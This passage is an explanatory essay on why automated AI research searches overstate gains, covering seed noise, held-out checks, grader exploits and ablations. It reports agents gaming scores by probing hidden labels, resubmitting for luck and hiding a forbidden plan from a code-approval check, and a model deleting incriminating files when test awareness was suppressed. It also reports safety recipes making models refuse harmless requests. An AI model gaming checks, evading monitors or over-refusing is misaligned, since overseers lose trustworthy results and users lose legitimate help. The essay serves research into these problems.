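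The agents had proposed some good skills. In another pool of 100, choosing the best skill for each task gave results 3.3 to 3.4 points better than the same procedure would have given if all the skills were equal. The best single skill solved 57.5% of attempts, against an average of 49.2%. This is weaker evidence, because 57.5% is the highest of a hundred scores, each based on 160 attempts, and luck alone could produce much of that lead.

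Finally, they retested every intermediate result from 16 searches on Terminal-Bench. The gains had reached 6.9 to 9.0 points by the searches' own scores, but on retesting, the changes ranged from a 0.4-point gain to a 3.2-point loss.

Searches over training recipes are not always this unreliable. Loss on held-out text is usually less noisy than a Terminal-Bench score, because it averages over a great many predictions instead of marking each task pass or fail. In Shazeer's experiment, GEGLU's lead over the ordinary layer was eleven times the variation between repeated runs, so a single comparison would almost certainly have found it. Zeng and colleagues also mention searches for programs with exact scores, where gains do accumulate steadily. How reliable a search is depends on the ratio of noise to true differences between candidates, which many teams have never measured.

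*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that compared training recipes. After repeating one recipe with different seeds, the researchers concluded that they had been "reporting differences finer than our ruler could resolve". The usual error bar reflects only the variation from the choice of test questions, and in their project the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large.

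### Repeat runs and their cost

The most direct remedy is to retrain the winner with seeds that weren't used in the search. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes software for aerospace control problems that does this automatically. It first measures the noise between seeds. It then reruns the agent's best result with fresh seeds, and accepts the gain only if it exceeds the noise by a set margin and the result meets the problem's constraints on every seed. Agents sometimes discover the noise themselves. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), an agent developed strategies for a simulated game, which were scored by the reward of the worst-off player. The agent found that identical settings could score 295 on one set of seeds and 100 on another, and it raised the number of seeds per evaluation from 5 to 12.

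Rerunning all 1,000 recipes from the worked example would take a lot of compute, but the team could rerun only the best ten. Training each of those with 20 fresh seeds and choosing by the new averages would add 200 runs, a fifth as many as the original search. The chosen recipe would then be about 0.8 points better than average instead of 0.5, and its new average would overstate its quality by less than 0.1 points. Without extra runs, the team could still do better by testing 250 recipes with four seeds each, which would make the winner about 0.65 points better than average.

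Scoring the winning model on the held-out suite takes less compute than retraining, but it doesn't remove all the luck. If a lucky seed produced an unusually good model, that model will do well on new problems too. This is fine for a team that only wants to use the model, but a team that wants to reuse the recipe needs new training runs, since the next seed will probably be less lucky.

Hu and Tang tested a check of this kind for instructions. They scored the first and the current instruction on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This used a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget and removed the average bias from the reported gain. The typical error of a single estimate fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which was still as large as a typical gain. A small test on fresh questions can therefore stop a team from exaggerating its progress on average, but it often cannot confirm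 that a particular search made any progress.

#### Comparing recipes on a shared seed

Another method reduces the noise in each comparison, so fewer runs are needed. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 searches in which 18 language models tried to speed up the training of a small GPT model. The starting recipe needed 3,290 training steps to reach a loss of 3.28, and the agents had to reach that loss in fewer. The best, Claude Fable 5, did it in 2,726.

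Prime Intellect gave the agents an estimate of the noise that was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated among the best results. In 42 runs, the agent also found that training the same recipe twice with the same seed gives slightly different losses, because GPUs don't always perform calculations in the same order. This variation was much smaller than the variation between seeds, so several models began to compare recipes on a shared seed.

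The advantage comes from luck that both recipes have in common. If a seed happens to give a helpful order of the training data, it may help both versions, and the benefit disappears when the agent subtracts one score from the other. For two recipes with equally noisy scores, the variance of the difference is

2σ²(1 − ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between their scores when they share a seed. With separate seeds, ρ is zero. If it were 0.9 with shared seeds, the team would need only a tenth as many runs to detect the same difference.

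The correlation between two recipes run on the same seed depends on how they differ. If their learning rates differ slightly, they may respond to the seed in much the same way. If one has an extra layer, the same seed may produce quite different initial weights, and the recipes will share little of the luck. A precise comparison on one seed can also be misleading, since a change may help with that seed and hurt with the next. Small variation between repeats on one seed doesn't rule this out. Shared seeds are best for screening many changes with little compute, and a change that passes still needs a test on several seeds.

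Prime Intellect's rule for claiming a record requires the agent to train the recipe with eight fixed seeds that it cannot alter, and the average loss must be below 3.27859, not just below 3.28. A recipe whose true average loss was 3.28 would pass by luck about once in a thousand attempts. Under this rule, changing the seed from 42 to 137 could not count as an improvement. Each claim takes eight training runs, and the stronger models usually tested a borderline change on three seeds before running all eight. The rule would be weaker against an agent that submitted hundreds of claims, because each claim is another chance to be lucky and all of them use the same eight seeds.

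#### Choosing among the final candidates

A search can also use one set of data to guide its trials and another to choose the winner. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a research agent from Meta that enters machine-learning competitions. In earlier experiments described there, the agents had produced better candidates than the ones they picked. Choosing the final entry by its true test score, which a real competitor cannot see, would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points.

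In the usual setup, the agents scored their own work and could split the data differently each time, so a poor solution could be kept because of a lucky split. AIRA2 instead reserves two tenths of the training data before the search begins. A separate program scores every candidate on the first tenth without showing the agent the answers, and uses the second only for the final choice. The agent's average rank among human competitors was 13.0 percentile points higher with this arrangement than without it after 24 hours, and 18.4 points higher after 72. Without it, the agent did not improve over the extra two days of searching.

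Most of the benefit came from scoring every candidate in the same way, on data whose answers the agent could not see. The final choice added little, since candidates that the program chose with the first tenth of the data did almost as well as those it chose with the second. Setting aside these two tenths left the agents with a fifth less data to train their models on. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation was the main cause of the decline in earlier systems, which some of the same researchers had attributed to overfitting in a 2025 paper. They expect that overfitting may become a real problem as agents get more computing power.

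### Gains too large to be luck

A gain of 20 points would stand out even in a noisy search. Zeng and colleagues found such gains in published work and in their own experiments. To learn where the gains came from, they examined the largest reported ones on twelve benchmarks, using three models. For each gain, they read the instructions a search had produced and, with a language model's help, picked the one-sentence rule that seemed most responsible. They then added only that rule to the original agent.

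In the 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a reported gain of more than 3 points, the single sentence recovered a median of 90% of the gain. Most of the sentences exploited a weakness in the test. For example, the grading program for the spreadsheet benchmark did not recalculate formulas, so it treated every cell with a formula as empty. An agent that wrote plain numbers into the cells could score higher without being any better at the task. Other sentences specified the only answer format a grader would accept.

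The researchers repaired the tests that had such weaknesses, either by restoring the official version or by grading the meaning of an answer instead of its form. They then rescored the same agents, and the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Searching again with the repaired tests did not bring the large gains back.

These gains survived selection because the tests rewarded the same behaviour on most tasks, making the improvement large compared with the noise. In a search over training recipes, a change that taught the model to exploit such a grader could stand out in the same way. Retraining the model with fresh seeds would confirm the higher score without revealing the exploit.

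## When the winner scored well for the wrong reason

A recipe wins for the wrong reason when it gets the highest score by doing something the developers did not want. For example, the arithmetic recipe gains marks only by teaching the model to put its answer on the last line, where the grading program looks for it. Repeat runs expose a lucky winner, but they make this kind of winner look more trustworthy because the gain reappears with every new seed.

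Whether the reason is wrong depends on what the recipe is for. If pupils will use the model through an app that also reads only the last line, tidy formatting is a real improvement. The score is the same with or without such an app, so a reviewer has to know what the developers wanted.

### Four kinds of wrong reason

A recipe can win because answers have leaked into the training data. Some of the 20,000 worked solutions may belong to problems in the development suite, and a recipe that shows those solutions to the model more often will score higher because the model has memorized them. Teams usually check for leaks by searching the training data for copies of test questions. Burstein, Adiga and colleagues point out in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* that this search misses synthetic training data that closely resembles a benchmark without containing any of it. They measure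 the effect by how much the added data widen the gap between accuracy on the benchmark and accuracy on comparable questions that the developers held back.

A quirk of the grader can have the same effect without a leak. The last-line rule is one example. Another comes from Zeng and colleagues' audit of large gains, where a spreadsheet grader treated cells with formulas as empty. The problems may also have a quirk. If they all come from one textbook in which the word "altogether" nearly always calls for addition, a model that adds whenever the word appears will do well on that textbook and badly on others.

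Finally, the measure may not match what people want. If the team wants to help pupils learn, counting correct answers doesn't measure whether pupils can follow the model's working. A recipe that trains on very terse solutions might get the most correct answers and still produce a model that teaches poorly.

| Wrong reason | The gain survives | The gain shrinks with |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | New seeds | Problems unlike any in the training data |
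| Quirk of the grader | New seeds and new problems | A different grader |
| Pattern in the dataset | New seeds and new problems from the same source | Problems from a source without the pattern |
| Measure that departs from what people want | All of the above | Judgement by the people the model is meant for |

The checks in the last column are easy to name but hard to choose in advance, because a team needs some idea of what the pattern is to pick a source that lacks it.

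### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Anthropic learned this while studying a problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers imitate that situation by having a small, weak model supervise a stronger one. The weak model labels a set of examples, often wrongly, and the researchers look for a training method that makes the strong model perform better than the weak one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents search for such methods.

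They scored each method by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same strong model after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's mistakes did not lower the student's accuracy.

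The teacher had half a billion weights and the student four billion. The three tasks were to pick the better of two chat replies, to judge whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and to judge whether a program is correct. The main search used only the chat task. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on it, and the best PGR they reached was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Each had its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and its own broad research direction, and they shared findings and code through a forum. The researchers kept the correct labels out of the sandboxes, so agents sent their predictions to a remote server for scoring.

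Wen and colleagues call the test set held-out because the models did not train on it. But the agents could submit without limit and saw every score, so it worked as a development set, and 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. Still, luck is very unlikely to explain most of the gap between 0.23 and 0.97.

#### Routes that nobody predicted

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most frequent answer was often the right one, which let them judge solutions while ignoring the weak teacher. On the programming task, they wrote tests and ran the programs. They also grouped programs that probably came from the same language model and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. The researchers had mixed programs from several models to prevent a different bias.

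Other high scores came from exploiting the scoring process. One agent trained with many seeds, kept the luckiest model, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the cycle. Agents also inferred some of the hidden labels by making small changes to their submissions and observing how the score changed.

None of the researchers had predicted this, though they had worked hard to make the tasks resistant to such tricks. In the programming task, for example, they had balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that agents couldn't use difficulty alone to guess whether a program was correct. When the researchers patched one weakness, the agents found another. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, at about ten in hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

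Taking the most common answer and running the code were wrong here because the study was meant to prepare for problems whose answers nobody can check. Both are otherwise sensible ways to find out what is correct. A reviewer who knew only that the student had become very accurate would have had no reason to object.

#### Shortcuts that passed the harder test

Researchers usually guard against such patterns with an out-of-distribution test, whose questions differ systematically from the training data. Each task in the study had one. The mathematics test used problems from a different competition, and the programming test used harder problems from the same collection. The methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on these tests.

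The study's most important warning is that a shortcut can also work on out-of-distribution tests. The likely explanation is that whatever created a pattern in the original data also created it in the new data. If the most common answer tends to be right on one set of competition problems, it will probably tend to be right on another. An out-of-distribution test exposes a shortcut only if it breaks the pattern the shortcut depends on, and the people who designed these tests did not know about the patterns. Wen and colleagues recommend using several datasets during a search and then testing the winner on new ones.

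They moved two methods from the chat task, the highest-scoring one and one other, to mathematics and programming. They could retune each method's settings but not change how it worked. The highest-scoring method succeeded on both tasks, while the other succeeded on mathematics but failed on programming. That second method relied heavily on what the strong model could judge before any training, and the model was much worse at judging code.

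The researchers also tried one of the leading methods, which had a PGR of 0.78 in the search, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, partly from the strong model's own untrained opinion, and corrects the labels accordingly. In production it raised the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Sonnet's untrained preferences between the replies were too slight to correct the labels much. The researchers had asked it only for a one-letter choice, and suspect that letting it reason first would have produced clearer preferences. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether the method could work at that scale, but it shows how much a gain can depend on the models and data of the original search.

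In both cases the researchers could say what had gone wrong, so they understood a good deal about the methods. Predicting the failures would have been better evidence of that understanding.

#### Understandable for now

Wen and colleagues say they can still understand the agents' methods, and that doing so takes them far less time than inventing the methods would. They describe a few ideas as "alien", such as keeping the examples whose weak labels fit the way the strong model groups similar texts internally, though a person can follow even that one. They expect hard-to-verify methods to appear eventually if searches reward only results, and they suggest training agents to keep their work legible.

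Their optimism is about understanding how the methods work, which is easier than establishing why a method scored well. Anyone can understand the trick of choosing the most common answer, but it was hard to find because nobody had thought to look for it.

### Scoring on several tests at once

A follow-up in August 2026 built some of these lessons into the search. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the task of reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. The misbehaviour included deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Each trial trained a model for about half an hour on one GPU.

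The score combined three to five benchmarks for the same misbehaviour. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the recipe had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these shares. Because the geometric mean multiplies the shares together, a recipe that failed to improve on just one benchmark scored zero overall, even if it did well on the others. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions, and nobody told them which additional benchmark the researchers had held back.

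The top recipe beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The leading recipes also beat it in nearly all comparisons using Petri, an automated audit in which another language model invents situations and plays them out over several turns. The audit results are much stronger evidence than a high score in the search, because the audit shared no scenarios or format with the benchmarks.

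To see whether the mixture of benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues ran a search on just one, a test of resistance to hidden instructions. The winner closed 70.9% of the distance to a perfect score on that test. On two other tests of the same resistance, it closed 2.0% of the distance on one and moved 11.9% in the wrong direction on the other. They repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to help with something harmful, and gave each of three eight-agent teams a different benchmark. Every team made progress on its own benchmark, but on the rest the winners did about as well, on average, as the untrained model.

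The jailbreak searches also rewarded models for refusing harmless requests. On one benchmark, recipes that failed a separate check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the distance, while those that passed closed 28.6%. The most extreme model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. A week-long search on a larger model, with recipes scored by Petri, also had this problem. The highest-scoring recipe reached 48.0 but made the model refuse harmless requests more often, and the best recipe that passed all the checks reached 21.6. Another check looked for gibberish, because nonsense contains nothing harmful for the judge to flag.

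These checks work because somebody foresaw the problem, but they have limits. In all ten searches on small models, the winning recipe lowered the score on a test of following instructions, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. All ten recipes still passed the check, because with 200 questions the researchers could not distinguish a drop of that size from noise. Some of the changes that improved safety may therefore also have made the models worse at following ordinary instructions.

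Chen and colleagues' deception audit also bears on the choice of foil. They scored recipes from different parts of the ranking on a scale where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a recipe from the middle of the ranking 5.4, and the winner 5.7. The search had clearly found something that reduced deception, but whatever ranked the winner above the middle recipe made no visible difference in the audit. The audit covered only four recipes, so this is suggestive at most, and for hidden instructions the winner did slightly better than the middle recipe.

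A language-model monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 trials. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents had built training data that imitated a benchmark or had hidden a forbidden plan from the program that approved their code. None of the flagged trials became a reported winner. The count includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

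### When people disagree with the metric

Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* compares an agent's metric with the opinions of about 300 people. Prolific sells access to paid human raters, so it benefits from the conclusion that automatic metrics need human ratings. It has published the individual judgements, which lets others check its analysis.

The experiment adapted Karpathy's loop to post-training. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to improve a small chat model using pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. The training method, direct preference optimisation, makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The metric was the share of held-out pairs on which training had shifted the model towards the better answer. The untrained model scores 0.500 by definition, because nothing has shifted.

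After 50 experiments, the agent settled on a recipe that scored 0.492. A researcher then spent about five minutes talking with the same model and asked it to review the experiments and propose something new. It suggested training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model (LoRA), and using only pairs in which one answer was clearly better. This led to two more recipes, which differed only in the number of added weights. Raters then made 1,507 judgements comparing answers from all the models, without knowing which model had produced which answer.

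| Recipe | Metric | Raters preferred it to the untrained model | Strength across all comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: default settings | 0.464 | 52.7% | 0.86 |
| B: the agent's choice | 0.492 | 52.1% | 1.04 |
| C: small addition, filtered pairs | 0.628 | 66.4% | 1.17 |
| D: larger addition, filtered pairs | 0.648 | 59.7% | 1.11 |

Prolific emphasises that the metric put D first while the raters put C first. It attributes this to the labels, because GPT-4 chose the better answer in each pair and tends to favour long, heavily structured answers. A model with more added weights can imitate that style more closely than people like. Some of the answers fit this explanation. Asked for a haiku about autumn, the model trained with recipe D produced one repetitive verse after another, and all three raters preferred the three lines from recipe B.

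The ratings don't establish that C is better than D. When raters compared the two directly, they chose D 52.1% of the time, with an uncertainty range of 43% to 61%. Prolific's technical report, *When does an AI metric agree with humans?*, calls C and D "statistically separable by humans", but its table contradicts this. Prolific also cites a rank correlation of 0.80 between the metric and the raters, but with only four recipes, a random ordering would agree at least that well one time in six.

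The metric and the raters disagreed more sharply elsewhere in the same table. The metric rose from 0.492 for B to 0.648 for D, a very large step in this project, yet raters who saw the two side by side chose D only 46.4% of the time. They chose C over B 51.2% of the time. Both figures are consistent with no preference. The same raters did prefer C and D to the untrained model and to recipe A, so the metric correctly indicated that these recipes had improved something, but it was a poor guide to how much people would notice.

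This was a single search on one very small model, and raters often disagreed about the same pair of answers. Still, D probably scored highest partly because it agreed best with GPT-4. A larger held-out suite with labels from the same source would have confirmed D's lead.

### Safety scores and models that recognise tests

Suppose a search scores recipes by how rarely the trained model misbehaves in staged situations, but developers want a model that also behaves well in real ones. A recipe may win because it happens to make the model better at noticing that a situation is staged, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This ability can distort the score even if the model isn't scheming. Anthropic has pointed out that noticing a test might simply remind the model of its principles.

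Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) provides the most detailed evidence. The researchers looked for patterns of activity inside the model that are stronger when it reads that it is being tested than when it reads that it is in an ordinary conversation. They then suppressed those patterns in staged situations, including one where the model could delete incriminating files during a gap in monitoring. The model normally refused, without mentioning a test, but with suppression it deleted the files.

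The effect varied widely between tests. In 50 situations that offered a chance to sabotage research, Sonnet 4.5 always remarked that it was being tested and never misbehaved. Suppression raised misbehaviour to a few per cent, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in over 40% of such situations. In situations involving financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero even with suppression.

Anthropic also compared the final model with an earlier checkpoint from the same training, which is close to testing why a recipe worked. Suppression increased misbehaviour much more in the earlier checkpoint, in some cases beyond the level of Sonnet 4. One internal pattern, associated with fake or suspicious content, had grown stronger on staged situations during training, and suppressing it made the model behave worse. Anthropic concluded that some of the improvement over training probably came from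 recognising tests and some did not. Suppression can also make a model behave worse by making it reason badly, but in the automated audits the strongest effects were much larger than those from suppressing random patterns.

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, was similarly cautious, saying it could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

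The effect looks weaker in some later models. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that suppression increased misbehaviour only slightly and in a few settings, and that suppressing random patterns sometimes had as large an effect. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, it reported modest increases, mainly in cooperation with harmful requests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model may take part in misuse more often in real use than the tests suggest. He also quotes another interpretation, that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse. If so, the model would do the same with a real request, and the good score would be deserved.

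Researchers outside Anthropic have found related effects in other models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six open models from four families all represent tests and ordinary use differently at some of their internal layers. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. But a model that recognises a test may not behave better. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments that changed models' awareness of tests, in which the size and direction of the effect on behaviour varied by model.

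#### How a recipe could teach this by accident

A recipe can teach a model to recognise tests even if nobody designed it to. During its training, Opus 4.5 remarked more and more often on being tested. Anthropic thinks this came partly from training the model to consider why a user might be making a request. One possible reason is that the user is testing the model.

Ordinary text may have a similar effect. In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on artificial documents describing typical features of safety tests, such as ethical dilemmas, placeholder names and unusually wide access to a computer system. The documents contained no test questions. In one set of staged situations, the rate of harmful actions by Nemotron, a model with 49 billion weights, fell from 39.7% to 2.8%. Its score improved on most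 of the benchmarks even when the researchers counted only answers that didn't mention a test.

The control models make this result harder to interpret. Qwen3 improved about as much as Nemotron in those situations, from 37.0% to 8.8%, and got slightly worse after training on random web pages. A third model, GLM, improved from 18.7% to 8.3%, but random web pages brought it down to 8.0%, so the documents about tests don't explain its improvement. Documents about ethical dilemmas might also teach a model something about ethics, which would help in real situations too, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from recognising a test. Either way, the result is a problem for someone reviewing a recipe, because an agent could add a collection of articles about AI research for an unrelated reason, see the safety score improve, and keep the change.

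#### Two recipes with the same score

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* later reported a case in which recipes that did equally well on a safety test differed elsewhere. The test measured how often a model would commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime when a staged situation gave it the chance. Training on examples of the model declining such chances, in situations very similar to those in the test, reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the examples so that the model also reasoned about its values reduced it to 3%.

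A very different dataset did just as well on the test with a twenty-eighth as much text, so the score alone gave no reason to choose between the two recipes. In this dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model itself is never tempted. The model trained on this advice did better than the others on a broader assessment that neither dataset resembled. Anthropic doesn't claim that the first recipe worked by teaching the model to recognise tests. That recipe may only have taught good behaviour in a narrow range of situations.

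Anthropic adds that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on its original test of this kind, in which some earlier models committed blackmail up to 96% of the time. The company's researchers give that score limited weight. Willison quotes the Haiku 4.5 system card, which leaves out the full results from the expanded version of the test because the model so often recognised that it was being tested. Recent models have also improved on the broader assessment, which is better evidence of progress.

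A search can try to screen out recipes that teach a model to recognise tests. In their searches on larger models, Chen and colleagues had a judge read each conversation and rate how clearly the model showed that it suspected a test. They rejected any recipe that raised the rating significantly above the untrained model's. This catches a model that mentions its suspicion but would miss one that doesn't, like Sonnet 4.5 in the situation with the incriminating files. Researchers discovered that model's suspicion only when they altered its internal activity.

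## What ablations can show about the cause of a gain

New seeds and new tests can show that a winning recipe is better than the one it replaced, but not which of its changes made it better. To find that out, a team needs ablations, which are simple when the winner contains a single change. Most winners contain several, and the usual ways of dividing the credit among them can give completely different answers even when the scores contain no noise.

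### Two changes that fix the same fault

Suppose that training in the arithmetic example often goes wrong early, when a few very large updates push the weights far from good values. The agent finds two fixes. Warmup starts with a low learning rate and raises it gradually, and clipping limits the size of each update. Either fix alone raises the score by 2 percentage points. Using both also raises it by 2, because they fix the same problem.

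If the team removes only warmup from the winning recipe, the score stays the same because clipping still prevents the large updates. Removing only clipping doesn't change the score either, so removing one change at a time gives each a credit of 0. If the team instead adds each change separately to the starting recipe, each raises the score by 2 points, which suggests a total gain of 4.

The team could also revert the changes one after another until it is back at the starting recipe. Fawcett and Hoos (2016) used such a path to compare two configurations of an algorithm, and Biedenkapp and colleagues (2017) reduced the computation by estimating scores with a statistical model instead of running every test. The drops in score along a path always add up to the whole gain. But here the first reversion doesn't lower the score and the second lowers it by 2 points, so this method attributes the whole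 gain to whichever change the team reverts last.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a group's winnings among its members, which removes this dependence by averaging over every order. Wever, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSHAP*, apply it to hyperparameters. Let v(S) be the gain over the starting recipe when a recipe contains only the changes in the set S. With n changes in all, the Shapley value of change i is

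φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is what i adds to the changes in S. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly those changes come before i. Warmup adds 2 points when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its value is 1, and so is the value of clipping. Shapley values always add up to the whole gain, interchangeable changes get equal credit, and a change that never affects the score gets none.

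An equal split can still hide how the changes interact. Two other changes might add nothing alone but 2 points together, and their Shapley values would also be 1 point each.

| Method | Two cures for one fault | Two changes that work only together |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one from the winner | 0 each | 2 each |
| Add one to the starting recipe | 2 each | 0 each |
| Shapley value | 1 each | 1 each |
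| Interaction | −2 | +2 |

The interaction between two changes is the gain from making both minus the sum of the gains from making each alone. A negative interaction means the changes overlap, and a positive one means they help each other. The team can calculate it from the same four average scores used for the Shapley values.

Hutter and colleagues (2014) used a different method, functional analysis of variance, which divides the variance in score across a whole range of possible recipes into parts that come from each setting alone and parts that come from combinations of settings. If half of the recipes have warmup and half, independently, have clipping, then warmup and clipping each account for a third of the variance, and their interaction accounts for the remaining third. But if 90% of the recipes have warmup and half still have clipping, warmup accounts for 47% and clipping for only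 5%, even though the two do the same job. An agent's trials are lopsided in this way because the agent usually leaves a successful change in place for the rest of the search. The method is better suited to finding settings worth tuning than to explaining why one recipe beat another.

### The cost of twenty changes

Karpathy's final recipe contained about 20 changes, which can be combined in 2²⁰ ways, or 1,048,576. Testing every combination with one five-minute run would take one GPU ten years. Removing one change at a time takes only 20 runs besides the winner's own, and testing every pair takes another 190. The team can also estimate Shapley values by adding the changes one at a time in randomly chosen orders. Fifty orders would need about 950 runs, or a little over three days. These counts assume a single seed, and small effects need many seeds.

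Sampling may work well enough if most changes act separately. Wever and colleagues found that single hyperparameters and small groups of them explained most of the improvement on their benchmarks, though larger groups sometimes interacted too. Changes to code are harder to separate than numerical settings. One edit may use a variable that another introduced, so some combinations won't run.

The search log lists the score after every change the loop kept, but it can't be treated as an ablation because the loop followed only one order, and the order affected which changes it kept. If the agent tries warmup first, the loop keeps it and then discards clipping for adding nothing. In the opposite order, it keeps clipping and discards warmup. Removing warmup from the recipe that kept it would show a real effect of 2 points, but not that clipping would have done just as well.

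A change that raised the score when the loop kept it may do nothing in the final recipe, because a later change has made it redundant. The winner's curse also inflates the gains recorded in the log. An ablation of the final recipe with fresh seeds avoids both problems.

### The specialist agents at Carnegie Mellon

Ning, Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University describe searches that left unusually detailed records in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (May 2026). They had teams of agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, improve three public training recipes. Each agent specialised in one part of the recipe, such as the architecture, optimiser or data. Before a trial, it read a summary of the whole team's earlier trials. It then wrote down a hypothesis, edited the code and submitted it to a scoring program it could not change. People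 set up the tasks and prompts beforehand but did not choose or repair any trials during the searches.

| Task | Score | Start | Winner | Trials | Changes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | Bits per byte for a model that must fit in 16 MB (lower is better) | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | 900 | 36 |
| NanoChat-D12 | CORE benchmark score after at most 90 minutes of training (higher is better) | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | 200 | 5 |
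| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | Seconds to train an image classifier to 96% accuracy (lower is better) | 26.36 | 25.15 | 97 | 4 |

The improvements were 0.81%, 38.7% and 4.59%. The study ablated the search rather than the recipe. On Parameter Golf, the researchers ran 200 trials in which agents could not see the record of earlier trials. These agents found 3 improvements and reached 1.0774, while a team with the record found 16 and reached 1.0731 in the same number of trials. The researchers ran each kind of search only once, so some of the difference may be luck.

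Even this result doesn't show why the record helped. The best recipe was already close to the ten-minute limit on evaluation, and agents could learn this only from the record. Without the record, 61.5% of trials exceeded the limit, compared with 19.0% with it. The agents may have benefited from knowing which ideas had worked, or one sentence about the time limit might have helped them nearly as much. Giving a team that sentence instead of the record would distinguish between the two explanations.

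### Where the 38.7% came from

The log of the NanoChat search shows how the score rose:

| Change to the recipe | CORE afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Faster attention in every layer | 0.1695 | 0.0077 |
| More training tokens | 0.2029 | 0.0334 |
| More tokens again (two kept changes) | 0.2241 | 0.0212 |
| A learned adjustment to how likely each token is | 0.2244 | 0.0003 |

In the starting recipe, most layers used only nearby tokens (the pieces of text that the model processes), which normally saves computation. On the researchers' machines, however, these layers ran on slow general-purpose code, while those that used the whole text ran on a much faster routine. An agent specialising in systems noticed this and made every layer use the whole text. Later agents used the time this saved for more training.

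The largest single step supplied 0.0334 of the total gain of 0.0626, and the steps that added tokens supplied 87% of the total. The 0.0003 gain from the last step could easily be noise. The starting score comes from a single run, so the study has no measure of how much scores vary between seeds to compare that gain with.

We can't tell from the log whether the extra tokens caused most of the improvement, because the token step came after the attention step and may have been possible only because of it. Together, these first two steps gained 0.0411. If the old attention used up the whole 90 minutes, asking for more tokens without changing it would have gained nothing. The Shapley values would then be 0.0244 for attention and 0.0167 for tokens, so most of the credit would go to the faster attention. If the starting recipe had time to spare, and more tokens alone would have gained 0.030, the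 values would be 0.0094 for attention and 0.0317 for tokens.

Some of the gain may have come from training time that the original recipe left unused, in which case anyone could have obtained it by training that recipe for longer. Ning and colleagues summarise the change in the data ratio as "12 to 100 to 130", although an appendix describes the same three numbers as a split between stages of training. If the numbers are successive settings, the final run used about eleven times as much data as the first, and a faster attention routine is unlikely to have freed enough time for that.

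Training four recipes would settle the question: the old and new attention, each with the original number of tokens and with as many as fit into 90 minutes. Five seeds of each would take at most 240 GPU-hours, a tenth of the researchers' stated upper limit of 2,400 for the search. Outsiders could do this, because the team released its code, final recipes and a table of trials. Many teams release less. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 research systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

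#### What "a better recipe" means

Whether the NanoChat winner is a better recipe depends on what the developers hold fixed. It produces a better model in 90 minutes on those machines, which was the task, but the model may not learn much more from each token. To test that, the team would have to train with both recipes on the same number of tokens, regardless of how long each run takes.

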